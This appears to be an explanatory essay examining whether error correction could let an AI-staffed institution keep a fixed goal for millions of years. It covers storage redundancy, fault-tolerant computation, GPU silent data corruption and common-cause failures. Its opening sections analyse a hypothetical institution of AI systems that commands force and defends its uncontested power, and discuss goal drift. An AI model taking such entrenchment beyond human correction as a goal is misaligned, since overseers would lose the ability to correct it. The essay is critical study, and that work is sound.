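# Digital Error Correction and the Feasibility of Very Long AI-Enforced Lock-In

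## What the argument claims

Digital error correction stores and processes data with redundancy, meaning more copies or more bits than the information needs, so that a machine can detect and undo errors. Some writers on the long-term future argue that once AI systems can do all the work of running an institution, the institution could keep a fixed goal for millions of years, because the goal would be stored as data that can be copied without loss. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) presents the argument most fully.

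Suppose that the major powers agree to ban a class of weapons of mass destruction, a goal those authors mention, and want the ban to hold for a million years, about 200 times as long as writing has existed. They set up an institution staffed entirely by AI systems, which inspect laboratories, command whatever force enforcement requires, and run the power stations and chip factories they depend on. Over the million years, the institution's chips fail and are replaced many thousands of times, data centres burn down, and the languages of the treaty die out. According to the argument, the institution could still be enforcing the same ban at the end, as its founders understood it.

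Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as an event after which an important feature of the long-term future, uncertain before, has far fewer likely outcomes. Before the founding, nobody could say whether the weapons would exist in half a million years. After it, if the argument is right, one could say so with some confidence. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord instead defines lock-in as something that makes key aspects of a civilisation's future almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it is unclear who would be unable to make the change when the world is full of AI systems built to dislike certain changes. They acknowledge that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current opinions from a thoughtful society that has reflected for a long time, remains open to argument and is unlikely to change its mind.

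Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The argument does not require superintelligence, and its authors suspect that something short of AGI might be enough. Most AI systems today are neural networks, whose weights are the stored numbers that determine how a trained network behaves. An AI system has a goal, as the term is used here, if it systematically picks actions that are good at achieving that goal, even if it sometimes makes accidental mistakes.

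Goal drift is a change in what a system or institution pursues that its original goal would not endorse. The inspectors' goal would have drifted if they came to maximise the number of inspections while missing weapons, even if the institution kept its name. Learning a better way to find hidden laboratories would not be drift, because it serves the original goal.

### Successors, texts and copied minds

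Institutions have so far had to rely on people to carry their goals forward, and those people eventually die. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who regards succession as by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also report an analysis by Anders Sandberg that gives ageing a smaller role, since without it the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. The two findings are compatible because Caplan's concerns regimes' ideology and Sandberg's concerns how long rulers stay in power. But Sandberg's figure suggests that an immortal ruler would not necessarily rule permanently, because dictators usually lose power for reasons other than ageing.

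Founders who distrust their successors can write down their wishes. The text may last for thousands of years, but it offers little guidance on cases its writers never imagined. *AGI and Lock-in* uses the example of the Bible, whose words survive even though nobody can now determine what its writers would have thought about the moral dilemmas that new technologies raise. The weapons treaty would have the same problem. Its drafters had certain devices in mind, and some later century will produce a device that fits the wording but not the purpose, or the reverse. Officials then have to interpret the treaty, and their own concerns influence how they do it, so the rule people follow can change even though the text stays intact.

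A mind can answer questions that its makers did not foresee. If whole-brain emulation (running a working copy of a human brain as software) becomes possible, the founders could leave emulations of themselves for the institution to consult on each new case. If it does not, they could train an AGI for the role. The AGI could talk at length with the founders about edge cases, and keep a large store of data about them to predict what they would have said.

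Either way, the mind is a file. An engineer can copy it exactly, store the copies on different continents, and start one in the year 900,000 that matches the founders' original bit for bit. No human heir resembles a predecessor that closely, and readers of a scripture cannot consult its author. This is the argument's strongest point, and it depends on error correction because the advantage disappears if the file decays. That is why the argument gives error correction such a prominent place.

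### The six premises

However, an exact copy of a mind on a disk does not enforce anything by itself, so the argument needs six premises to get from the file to a million years of enforcement.

1. Founders can store a complex goal digitally, in the weights of an AI system or in an emulated mind.
2. The stored bits can stay intact.
3. Machines can compute on those bits reliably.
4. Copies and replacement hardware survive local losses.
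5. The running system keeps pursuing the stored goal while it learns and acts.
6. Nobody able to override it does so. An override is a deliberate change to the system or its goal, by people or AI systems inside or outside the institution.

Error correction in the strict sense restores a damaged pattern of bits to its original state, as premise 2 requires. It also satisfies premise 3, because a machine can run each step of a computation several times on separate hardware and pass on the most common result. Finnveden and colleagues note that error correction requires the data to be discrete, as it is in nearly all AI systems today, and errors to be largely independent of one another.

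Because of the second condition, error correction supports only part of premise 4. A meteor that hits a computer damages all its bits at once, and no arrangement of bits inside that computer will help. Copies elsewhere will help if the same event does not reach them too, so redundancy protects against a fire or earthquake that strikes one site. But error correction does not help with mining materials, making chips, building and powering new machines, or getting old software to run on them, and someone still has to do all of these.

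Premise 1 concerns whether the founders can put their goal into digital form. If the file encodes something subtly different from what they meant, error correction will preserve the mistake as accurately as it would have preserved the intended goal.

The difficulty with premise 5 is that a working institution has to learn. Its inspectors must learn about new physics and new ways to hide a laboratory, and in many designs learning would change the same numbers that encode the goal. An error-correcting code cannot distinguish a good change from a bad one. It can undo departures from a stored pattern, but if the system deliberately writes a new pattern, the code will protect the new one. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that lossless storage preserves the information content of values but "doesn't entirely remove the possibility of value-drift". They offer other remedies, such as restarting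 systems from an earlier state and having AI systems supervise one another. These ways of managing the system may work, but no theorem about error correction guarantees that they will.

*Increasingly bizarre typos?*, a blog post, is unusually direct about this difficulty, although it concerns mistakes in thinking and never mentions institutions. It starts from the threshold theorems of computer science, which show that if each component of a machine fails at a rate below some fixed threshold, a moderate amount of extra machinery brings the error rate of the whole exponentially close to zero. The post concludes that an AI system able to design itself could avoid errors whenever it wanted to, with arbitrarily high probability.

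It then concedes that "error" is a fuzzy notion for human-like thought, and that defining it in general would amount to specifying AI formally. It answers that recognising a bad thought is often easier than having a good one, and that correction is possible wherever this is so. That is plausible for a faulty proof, but much less so for a slow change in what "weapon" means to an inspector, because the judge that ought to notice the change may have undergone it too.

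Error correction does not support premise 6, because someone who controls all the copies can replace the goal in each of them, and error correction will then preserve the replacement. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore assumes a dominant institution that has uncontested military and economic power and acts to keep it, so that no outsider can interfere.

### Possible, feasible, likely

People who discuss very long lock-in often conflate three claims of different strength. The weakest is that lock-in is possible in principle, meaning that no law of physics or logic rules it out. A stronger claim is that it is feasible, meaning that a well-resourced actor who wanted it could bring it about with technology we can reasonably expect. The third is that it is likely, which depends on whether anyone will want it, fund it and avoid being stopped.

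Finnveden and colleagues argue that very long AI-enforced lock-in is feasible. They explicitly go beyond what is merely conceivable, but they discuss likelihood only briefly. They are least confident that AI systems can be kept to their goals. Their conclusion assumes that AGI exists and that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. The institution would last only until something external stopped it or its own values implied that it should stop. A constitution that allows amendment by vote could therefore be locked in, in their sense, even if its laws changed every year.

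Lock-in also requires a solution to the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue the goal its designers intend. The authors acknowledge that nobody has one, but they think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. Human-level systems would be enough, so nobody would have to align a superintelligence. A dominant institution could forbid rival AI, so it could use slow and expensive systems and put enormous effort into inspecting them. The system's values would also not have to match the founders' perfectly. An enforcer of the weapons ban could handle a few odd cases differently from its founders and still stop every flagrant violation. These are fair reasons to think the problem is easier, but they do not show that it has a solution. The authors claim only that it probably does, given enough time and investment.

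An objection to one of these claims may leave the others standing. Someone who objects that the great powers would never agree on such an institution is questioning whether lock-in is likely, not whether it is feasible. The objection may well be correct, and Finnveden and colleagues themselves regard coordination as a bigger obstacle than cost. Similarly, the fact that a file can be copied forever without loss doesn't show that any actor could keep a whole institution on course, or what would have to be given up to do so. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident about lock-in for millions of years on Earth because an institution could, if necessary, halt all technological and social change. Lock-in that required total stagnation would be much less attractive than lock-in that didn't.

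The authors offer one general argument about likelihood. If there is some fixed chance every year that society enters a stable state, then over a long enough period it almost certainly will enter one. The reasoning is valid, but it requires that the yearly chance stay above some minimum and that society never leave the stable state once it enters. The six premises concern whether such states are possible. The argument also doesn't show that anyone would have chosen the stable state. The authors allow that almost no humans might want to build an institution whose goal they could not later change, and that values might settle down by default, with little effort from anyone, once all the major technologies exist.

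### Where the argument comes from

The idea that error correction could preserve a goal over very long periods is at least a decade older than the 2022 report. Shulman (2012), in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, imagined two civilisations colonising space side by side, one that fills its star systems with happy people and one that cares only about expanding as fast as it can. He thought the pure expanders would have only a small advantage. This matters because a civilisation with a goal that diverts resources from expansion might be expected to lose that goal, or to lose out to competitors without it. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the post to support its claim that separate colonies could keep the same original goal across interstellar distances, given enough error correction.

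*Increasingly bizarre typos?* came later, since it mentions Deep Dream, an image program from 2015. Its argument resembles the case for lock-in, but the 2022 report does not cite it, so it is better not to treat it as a source for that case.

By 2021 the conclusion was circulating with little published argument behind it. Holden Karnofsky had argued in a series of essays that this might be the most important century in history, partly because advanced AI could make societies stable for billions of years. His follow-up, *Weak point in "most important century"*, listed lock-in among the weakest parts of the series and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy", with no in-depth technical report to back it. In July 2021, the physicist Jess Riedel's *Value lock-in notes* examined whether it was technically feasible to fix an AI's goals permanently. *AGI and Lock-in* grew partly out of an unfinished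 report that Riedel had begun at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Lukas Finnveden was its lead author, and Shulman contributed many of the ideas. William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which brought value lock-in to a wider readership, came out in the same year as *AGI and Lock-in*.

Enough redundancy can make errors as rare as required, but never impossible, and over an unlimited period a small constant risk of error becomes a certainty. Some later writing on lock-in drops the qualifications and wrongly claims that error correction could let an AI system in charge of some domain keep its control in exactly the same state, without error, forever.

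### The survival formula

A short formula shows how small the risk has to be. Let r be the failure rate, the chance per year that the arrangement ends, and suppose that it is the same every year. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − r, and the chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 − r) multiplied by itself T times. For small r this is very nearly

P = exp(−rT),

where exp is the exponential function. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, rT must be about 0.105, so r must be about 1 in 10 million per year. A failure rate of 1 in a million, which sounds almost as good, gives only a 37% chance. Historical institutions are nowhere near either figure. The Aztec empire lasted about a century, and an institution with a failure rate of 1 in 100 per year would have a chance of reaching a million years that begins, written as a decimal, with more than four thousand zeros.

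Failure rates from different causes add up. Premises 2 to 6 each name something that could go wrong in any given year: corrupted storage, faulty computation, loss of all the copies, goal drift, or an override. If each of these on its own left a 90% chance of surviving the million years, all five together would leave about 59%. Even if error correction cut the failure rate from corrupted bits to one in a trillion trillion per year, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an override would still mean the institution lasted only about ten thousand years on average. Premise 1 concerns a single event, whether the founders stored the right goal at the start, so the probability that they did multiplies the overall chance of survival.

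The constant rate is a simplification, and in one respect it is unfair to the argument. Finnveden and colleagues expect an institution to improve with practice. It might start out secure for a few decades, use that time to invest in more security, and continue from there. When r varies, the sum of the yearly rates replaces rT, and for a 90% chance that sum must still be no more than about 0.105. If the institution had a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 per year for its first fifty years, those years would use up nearly half of the allowance. The failure rate over the remaining 999,950 years could then average no more than about 1 in 18 million per year.

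## How data and computation can be kept free of errors

A computer stores everything, including the weights of an AI system, as bits, each of which is a 0 or a 1. In a memory chip, a bit is an electric charge, which can take any value within a range. The chip reads a charge above a certain level as 1 and a charge below it as 0. A charge that has leaked a little still reads as 1, and the chip restores it before it falls below that level. This is a form of error correction. *Increasingly bizarre typos?* argues that error correction is even more important than the bit, because without it no physical device could keep two values distinct.

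If a disturbance pushes the charge across the line, the chip holds a 0 where it used to hold a 1, and nothing about that 0 shows that it is wrong. Engineers call this a bit flip. *Cosmic rays flipping bits* (2019) describes an election in which one candidate had 4,096 more votes in the first count than in the recount, while every other total stayed the same. Computers store numbers as sums of powers of two, and 4,096 is 2¹², so the gap suggested that a single bit had flipped. The post attributes the flip to a cosmic ray. Premise 2 requires machines to notice and undo any such error in the stored goal. Premise 3 requires the same for the calculations that the institution's AI systems make.

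### Detecting damage and repairing it

The simplest protection is to store every bit three times, so that a 1 becomes 111. If one copy flips, the machine reads 101, takes the majority, and writes back 111. This works only if the machine checks the copies before a second one flips. If two have flipped, it reads 001 and writes back 000, overwriting the one good copy.

Storing three copies of all the data takes a lot of space, and often it is enough to detect that something has changed. A machine can do this with a checksum, a short value computed from the data. Suppose a file contains the numbers 12, 7 and 30, and the machine stores their sum, 49, next to them. If a bit flip turns the 7 into 23, the numbers add up to 65, which doesn't match the stored sum. The sum doesn't show which number is wrong, so the machine has to fetch a good copy from somewhere else. A sum can also miss errors that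 cancel out, as when 12 becomes 13 and 7 becomes 6.

A cryptographic hash is a checksum that makes it much harder to change a file without detection. The widely used SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, and changing one bit of the file changes about half of them. Nobody knows a practical way to produce two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so two data centres on different continents can confirm that they hold the same petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data by comparing 32-byte hashes. A hash can detect damage but, like an ordinary checksum, cannot repair it.

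A matching hash shows only that a file agrees with a reference value. The reference value needs its own protection, because someone who replaces both it and the file will pass every check. Later checks also won't detect any flaw that was already in the file when the founders hashed it. Cryptographers broke two older hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, within a few decades of their introduction, so an institution meant to last a million years should expect to change its hash function many times. Each time, it would have to check the file against the old value just before computing the new one.

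An error-correcting code adds extra bits that let a machine find and correct a limited number of errors, and it needs fewer extra bits than storing everything three times. Richard Hamming published the classic example in 1950. It adds three check bits, X, Y and Z, to four data bits, a, b, c and d. X is 1 if an odd number of a, b and d are 1, and 0 otherwise. Y follows the same rule for a, c and d, and Z for b, c and d. The data 1011 therefore get the check bits 010.

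Now suppose b flips, so the machine reads 1111. When it recalculates the check bits, X and Z differ from the stored values and Y matches. b is the only data bit that affects X and Z but not Y, so the machine flips it back. If only one check bit differs, that check bit itself has flipped.

Hamming's code stores four data bits in seven bits, while storing each bit three times would take twelve. If two of the seven bits flip, the code mistakenly changes a third bit that was correct. Server memory commonly uses a longer code of the same family, with eight check bits for every 64 data bits, and is then called ECC memory. This code repairs any single flip and detects any two.

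### What Shannon proved

Claude Shannon worked out in 1948 how much redundancy a given amount of noise calls for. His noisy-channel theorem concerns a channel, which is anything that takes bits in and later gives them back, possibly damaged. A telephone line is a channel, and so is a hard drive left in a vault for a year. If the channel flips each bit independently with probability p, its capacity is

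C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The capacity, C, is a limit on the share of stored bits that can carry data rather than redundancy. Shannon proved that for any share below C, some codes can make the chance of a decoding error as small as desired, provided that they work on long enough blocks of data. No code can do this for a share above C. If 1 bit in 100 flips, C is about 0.92, so storing each bit of data takes about 1.09 bits. If 1 bit in 10 flips, it takes about 1.9.

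With repetition, a lower error rate always requires more copies of every bit. Shannon showed that other codes can use longer blocks to push the chance of an error towards zero while the overhead per bit stays fixed, because the share of flipped bits becomes very predictable in a long block. Finnveden and colleagues rely on this theorem for their claim that near-perfect storage needs only a small constant factor of extra space. Shannon's proof doesn't supply the codes, but Finnveden and colleagues note that the best modern codes come close to his limit.

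Some of the theorem's assumptions may not hold for a million-year archive. In the form given above, the theorem assumes that errors occur independently and at a known rate. Engineers can cope with a burst of neighbouring errors by spreading the bits of each block across distant parts of the hardware, but no code can recover a block when too much of it is lost. The theorem also covers only one pass through the channel. An archive that repairs itself daily makes 365 million passes in a million years, each with a small chance of a decoding error, so its blocks must be long enough to keep the total chance of error very low. Shannon also assumed that the decoder makes no mistakes. For the institution, that assumption is part of premise 3, which needs a separate argument.

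### A petabyte for a billion years

*AGI and Lock-in* refers readers to a calculation that shows how little extra storage repetition can require. A reader had asked how much longer a petabyte of data would have to become for the chance of any error over a billion years to fall below 1%. A petabyte is 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 500 times the size of a trillion-parameter neural network's weights at two bytes each. In reply, Finnveden supposed that each stored bit flips with probability p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per day, that the machine stores N copies of every bit, and that once a day it resets all N copies to the majority value.

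Majority voting can't correct errors when there is only one copy of the data. At a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day, about 120,000 bits in a petabyte would flip every day. Over a billion years, or 3.65 × 10¹¹ days, the chance that a given bit never flips is exp(−1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ × 3.65 × 10¹¹), or about 0.4%.

With three copies, the machine loses a bit only if two of its copies flip on the same day. There are three possible pairs, so the daily chance is about 3p², or 6.8 × 10⁻²². Over a billion years, each bit has a 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance of going wrong, so the petabyte's 8 × 10¹⁵ bits would end up with about two million errors.

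With five copies of each bit, three have to flip on the same day to corrupt the majority, and there are ten ways to pick the three. If p is the daily chance that a single copy flips, the daily chance of corruption is about 10p³, or 3.4 × 10⁻³². Multiplying this by the number of days in a billion years and the number of bits in a petabyte gives about 0.0001, so the whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance of surviving intact. Finnveden concluded that five petabytes of storage are enough to keep one petabyte stable for that long.

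The same arithmetic covers other periods and seven copies:

| Copies of each bit | After a million years | After a billion years | After a trillion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 2,000 wrong bits | about 2 million wrong bits | about 2 billion wrong bits |
| 5 | 1 in 10 million chance of any error | 1 in 10,000 chance of any error | about 9% chance of any error |
| 7 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ chance of any error | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ chance of any error | 5 × 10⁻¹² chance of any error |

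Reliable storage needs few copies because adding copies reduces the risk of error far more than longer storage or more data increases it. Storing data ten times as long, or storing ten times as much, makes an error only ten times as likely. Adding two copies of each bit means that one more copy has to flip on the same day to cause an error. This multiplies the risk by roughly p, which at this error rate divides it by about 20 billion. The number of copies needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the time and the amount of data. In the survival formula, five copies give storage errors a failure rate of about 10⁻¹³ per year. A 90% chance of lasting a million years allows a failure rate of 1 in 10 million per year, which is a million times higher.

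The daily reset matters as much as the number of copies. If five copies are reset monthly instead of daily, the chance of an error over a billion years rises about 900-fold, to roughly 8.5%. With no resets, each copy would flip five or six times on average over that period, and the final vote would be about as likely to be wrong as right. Finnveden chose a daily reset but does not claim that this is the best interval. Much more frequent resets could interfere with normal use of the computer, and mistakes in resetting might then become the main source of error.

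Repetition is also a wasteful code. At this error rate, Shannon's formula gives a minimum overhead of less than a megabyte for the whole petabyte, though reaching it would require blocks far longer than any practical code could handle. Even so, five-fold repetition seems feasible. Storing five copies of every bit that a civilisation ever produced would be a heavy burden, but Finnveden pointed out that only a few crucial files need it, such as the minds of a few decision-makers.

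He assumed in his calculation that a working civilisation would supply electricity and replace hard drives before they wore out. He thought ageing would be the main difficulty for a drive sealed in a vault and left alone, since error correction is no help when the whole drive loses its magnetism. He addressed fires, earthquakes and accidental deletion separately, with copies at several sites.

### How often memory really fails

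Finnveden took his error rate from an online answer about computer memory, *Cosmic rays what is the probability they will affect a program*. That answer relies on a 1990s IBM estimate of about one cosmic-ray error per 256 megabytes of memory per month. This is weak evidence for a billion-year forecast. Finnveden thought the rate was probably too high, because working memory is more volatile than the storage an archive would use.

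Finnveden's rate is about 650 memory errors per billion hours per megabit, the unit engineers usually use. That is within the range of 200 to 5,000 that The Register's *Google* (2009) gives for earlier laboratory tests. But the article was reporting on *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, which followed a large fleet of commodity servers for two and a half years and found 25,000 to 70,000 errors in the same unit, around 40 to 110 times Finnveden's rate.

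If the true error rate is 100 times Finnveden's figure, each copy of a bit is 100 times as likely to flip on a given day, and three copies are a million times as likely to flip together. Five copies would then no longer be enough, because the petabyte would pick up about 100 wrong bits over a billion years. Seven copies would bring the chance of any error back down to about 5 in 10 million, and the institution would need only two more petabytes of storage.

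The uneven distribution of errors is a greater difficulty. In the Google study, a little over 8% of memory modules had errors in a given year, so the average rate doesn't describe either the error-free modules or the faulty ones. The evidence suggested that most errors came from lasting hardware faults rather than chance events such as cosmic rays. The Register reports that correctable errors became much more common after 10 to 18 months of use.

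Finnveden's formula multiplies p by itself, which is valid only if the copies flip independently. If all five copies of a bit are on the same failing module, they may well go wrong together, and the 99.99% figure no longer holds. An archive can largely avoid this by putting the copies on different modules, comparing them, and discarding any module whose copies differ from the others too often.

### Reliable computation from unreliable parts

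The scheme described so far relies on a perfect machine to count the votes. A real machine is built from the same sort of components as the memory it checks, so it can fail too. John von Neumann addressed this problem in lectures in 1952, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*.

Consider a gate, a small circuit, that takes three signals and outputs the majority. Suppose that each incoming signal is wrong with probability x, independently of the others, and that the gate gives the opposite of the right output with probability ε. At least two of the three inputs are wrong with probability 3x² − 2x³, so the output is wrong with probability

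ε + (1 − 2ε)(3x² − 2x³).

If the gate fails 1% of the time and the incoming signals are wrong 10% of the time, the output is wrong 3.7% of the time. Another layer of such gates reduces this to 1.4%, and with more layers it settles just above 1%. If the gate fails 20% of the time, voting increases the errors. Signals that start out wrong 20% of the time are wrong 26% of the time after one layer, then 30%, then 33%, and the error rate approaches 50%, at which point the signals carry no information. Voting with this kind of gate can hold errors in check indefinitely only if the gate's failure probability is below one in six. Von Neumann's main construction had to carry out logical operations as well as votes, so it needed components with a failure probability of roughly 1% or less.

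A signal on a single wire can be no more reliable than the last gate it passed through, so von Neumann carried each signal on a bundle of many wires and counted the bundle as 1 if most of its wires were 1. After every logical step, he added a layer of gates to correct errors in the bundle. Each gate output the majority value of three wires picked at random from the bundle. About 1% of the wires may be wrong at any moment, but the chance that most are wrong at once falls exponentially as the number of wires increases.

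That exponential determines how much redundancy a long computation needs. Suppose a computation has w operations, each using a bundle of k wires, and an operation fails with probability of about exp(−ck), where c depends on the quality of the gates. The chance that any operation fails is then at most w × exp(−ck). To keep this chance fixed at a small value as w grows, k has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of w, so the total work grows as w log w. Going from 10²⁰ operations to 10⁴⁰ only roughly doubles the width of the bundles. An institution that computes for a million years therefore needs little more redundancy in each operation than one that computes for a century.

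Later work reduced the overhead. Nicholas Pippenger showed that for some classes of functions, a constant multiple of the original number of gates is enough, without the logarithmic factor. Daniel Spielman found in 1996 that a parallel machine can keep its data inside an error-correcting code throughout the computation, whereas von Neumann had repeated every signal. For a computation that takes t steps on w processors, the extra hardware and time grow only as a power of log w, and the chance of failure is at most t × exp(−w^¼). With 100 million processors, this bound is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ per step.

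Péter Gács asked whether a system can store information for ever when every part of it is noisy, including the parts that make repairs. This is the version of the problem closest to an archive that has to maintain itself. He studied it using cellular automata, which are arrays of identical cells that repeatedly update their states based on those of their neighbours.

Andrei Toom had already found a simple rule that preserves information despite noise in two dimensions, in which each cell takes the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. Gács designed a single row of cells that can also do this, which many researchers had believed impossible. His proof runs to more than two hundred pages. In his design, groups of cells act as larger cells, which in turn form still larger ones, and each level repairs damage too extensive for the level below. If the row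 is infinitely long and the noise is below some threshold, it keeps its information forever. A finite row eventually loses its information, but the time before this happens grows very quickly with the row's length. At least for small random errors, no outside engineer with perfect tools is necessary.

### Wrong answers without an alarm

Finnveden and colleagues remark that normal hardware is reliable enough that people rarely bother with error-correcting computation. This is fair for a single computer, but training a large AI model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, and at that scale even rare faults happen regularly. The most troublesome fault is silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result and the error goes undetected. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips caused by radiation,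 and attributes the difference to the density of modern AI chips. In one case, a single miscalculation made rows of data disappear from the output of a data-processing job.

ByteDance has published the most detailed measurements. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training runs at the company (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computation). There were 18 incidents on 13 faulty chips, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have one about every eight days.

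Other companies have reported similar rates. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Meta that a cluster of 16,000 GPUs had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours. About 1.4% of these failures were silent corruption, which is also about one every eight days. The paper adds that Google sees one every week or two in clusters of its own chips. If nothing improved, an institution running 10,000 such chips for a million years would face about 45 million silent errors. All these figures are probably too low, since they count only the errors that somebody found. Of the 18 incidents at ByteDance, only three caused a visible failure.

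Every incident that Lei and colleagues detected came from a lasting fault rather than random noise, and recurred on the same chip seconds to days later. One chip passed all its tests after a reboot but began to corrupt results again a month later. The effects of these faults are also inconsistent. The researchers ran the same small training program 50 times on a chip known to be bad, and only one run went visibly wrong. When they repeated a single faulty calculation about 920,000 times, it gave three different wrong answers, including infinity and a large number with the wrong sign. Some faults appeared only when the numbers in the calculation fell within a certain range.

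Testing chips before use is not enough. Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs and found that standard stress tests miss more than 60% of such chips. Only a quarter of the faults showed up before the chips went into service, and 40% appeared after about a year, which suggests that chips wear out gradually. The two ByteDance papers disagree about whether memory causes silent corruption. Zheng and colleagues say that error-correcting code (ECC) protects memory and that memory doesn't cause silent corruption in their clusters, but Lei and colleagues traced one incident to a single flipped bit in GPU memory that ECC should have caught.

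A checksum can catch many of these errors while the chip is working. Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), whose sums are 41 and 93. A quicker way to get those sums is to add up each row of B, giving 11 and 15, and multiply A by the column of those two numbers. If a chip wrongly computes 54 instead of 50, the second row of the product adds up to 97, and the mismatch with 93 reveals the error. For matrices with thousands of rows and columns, the check takes thousands of times fewer operations than the multiplication.

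AI chips round their numbers coarsely to save time, so the two sums rarely agree exactly even when nothing is wrong. Lei and colleagues handled this by using the more precise totals that the chip keeps internally, and by repeating any suspicious calculation to see whether the results matched bit for bit. Checking a sample of the calculations in this way, together with other tests, slowed training by only 0.86%. Later checks found only one faulty chip that their system had missed.

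Detectors that use little computation can be much less thorough. The one in *TrainSDC* (2026) caught 71% of the faults that researchers deliberately introduced into one small language model and 63% in another. It caught little more than 40% of the faults that affected only ten numbers.

Errors that go uncorrected during training can alter a model's weights. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports that real defective machines generally produced wrong results infrequently, but some results were off by large factors. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) introduced faults into the training of three small language models and found that some faults permanently changed the weights. Recomputing the latest training step whenever a detector flagged a possible fault prevented much of the harm.

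Error correction would preserve any damage that the founders of a long-lived institution missed before storing a system. This is a limited problem, because they can test the finished system at length before they store it.

Once the institution is running, it can run each important calculation on three different chips, which training companies mostly find too expensive. This works only if healthy chips give identical answers. They often don't when running large neural networks, because the order in which chips add numbers affects the rounding. Zheng and colleagues removed these differences by fixing the order of operations and the random numbers, with no measurable loss of speed. They could then compare the hashes of two copies of a training run and treat any difference as a sign of a fault.

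The calculation has to run on three different chips, because a faulty chip can get it wrong all three times. At Meta's rate of one faulty device per thousand, three chips picked at random would include two or more faulty ones about three times in a million. Even then, two faulty chips would have to give the same wrong answer to the same calculation for it to become the majority result, and adding more chips would reduce the risk further.

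With enough copies, regular repair and votes across separate chips, an institution could make small, independent errors in discrete data negligible for a million years or much longer. Premises 2 and 3 are sound to that extent. However, the calculation for three chips assumes that their faults are unrelated. If a factory made the same mistake in all three, they could give the same wrong answer every time.

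## Shared failures and the replacement of hardware and software

In a common-cause failure, a single event or flaw damages many supposedly independent copies together. For example, one mistake at a factory can make three chips give the same wrong answer. Premise 4 holds that copies and replacement hardware survive local losses. Common-cause failures threaten it because they aren't local. The premise also depends on somebody making the replacement hardware and getting the old system to run on it.

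### Copies at five sites

To allow for accidents that ruin a whole archive, Finnveden supposed that the institution keeps its petabyte at five sites, and that each site has a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any given day. That is about one loss every three years, which he thought too high for a careful operator. Somebody notices each loss at once and replaces the copy within a day. The data then disappear only if all five sites fail on the same day, which has a probability of 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. A billion years has 3.65 × 10¹¹ days, so the chance that at least one site is working throughout is

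exp(−10⁻¹⁵ × 3.65 × 10¹¹) ≈ 99.96%.

Each site also stores every bit five times, so the whole scheme takes 25 petabytes. *Keeping Bits Safe* (2010), by the storage engineer David Rosenthal, reports that keeping one petabyte online at the San Diego Supercomputer Center cost about $1.05 million a year in 2008. At that price, 25 petabytes would cost about $26 million a year, which an institution that runs the world could easily afford.

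The result is sensitive to the speed of repair. If replacing a copy took ten days, so that all five sites had to fail within the same ten days, the 99.96% would drop to about 3%. The institution also has to notice the loss. In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, Baker, Shah and colleagues call damage that nobody has noticed yet a latent fault. They calculate that for data on a mirrored pair of disks, the average time until both copies are bad is 32 years if nobody looks for latent faults, and more than 6,000 years if the operator checks the disks three times a year. A rich institution should be able to repair copies quickly and notice damage early, since it can keep spare machines at every site and compare hashes every day.

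Independence is harder to secure. Suppose that one in a million of the losses at any site comes from an event that strikes all five. A site suffers 0.365 losses a year, so these shared events happen at a rate of 3.65 × 10⁻⁷ per year, or once every 2.7 million years. The chance of avoiding them for a million years is exp(−0.365), or about 69%. For a billion years it is exp(−365), which is practically zero. Extra sites soon stop helping, as the chances of keeping at least one working copy for a million years show:

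| Sites | All losses independent | One loss in a million shared |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69% | 48% |
| 4 | 99.96% | 69% |
| 5 | 99.99996% | 69% |
| 10 | all but certain | 69% |

A 99% chance of lasting a billion years requires a common-cause rate of no more than about 10⁻¹¹ per year, or one event in 100 billion years. Only one in 36 billion of the losses that Finnveden assumed could then be shared. A 90% chance of lasting a million years is far easier to achieve, but it still allows only about one loss in 3.5 million to be shared, even if nothing else ever goes wrong.

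### How copies fail together

The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration, and today's storage systems do much worse. In November 2019, the server maker HPE learned from a supplier that some of its solid-state drives would stop working after exactly 32,768 hours of operation, or about three years and nine months. That number is 2¹⁵, one more than the largest number a signed 16-bit counter can hold, and The Register (2019) suspected that the drives' built-in software, or firmware, used such a counter. HPE said that neither a failed drive nor its data could be recovered, and that drives put into service together "will likely fail nearly simultaneously".

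Three months later, HPE learned of a similar defect in other drives, which failed at 40,000 hours. The company pointed out that other firms used the same drives. A buyer who had bought several brands as a precaution could therefore still have ended up with the same flaw in every machine.

Something like this seems to have happened to the website Hacker News in July 2022. Its main server failed, its operators switched to the fallback server, and that failed too, so they had to restore the site from backups. The Stack reports that the 40,000-hour defect was the likely cause.

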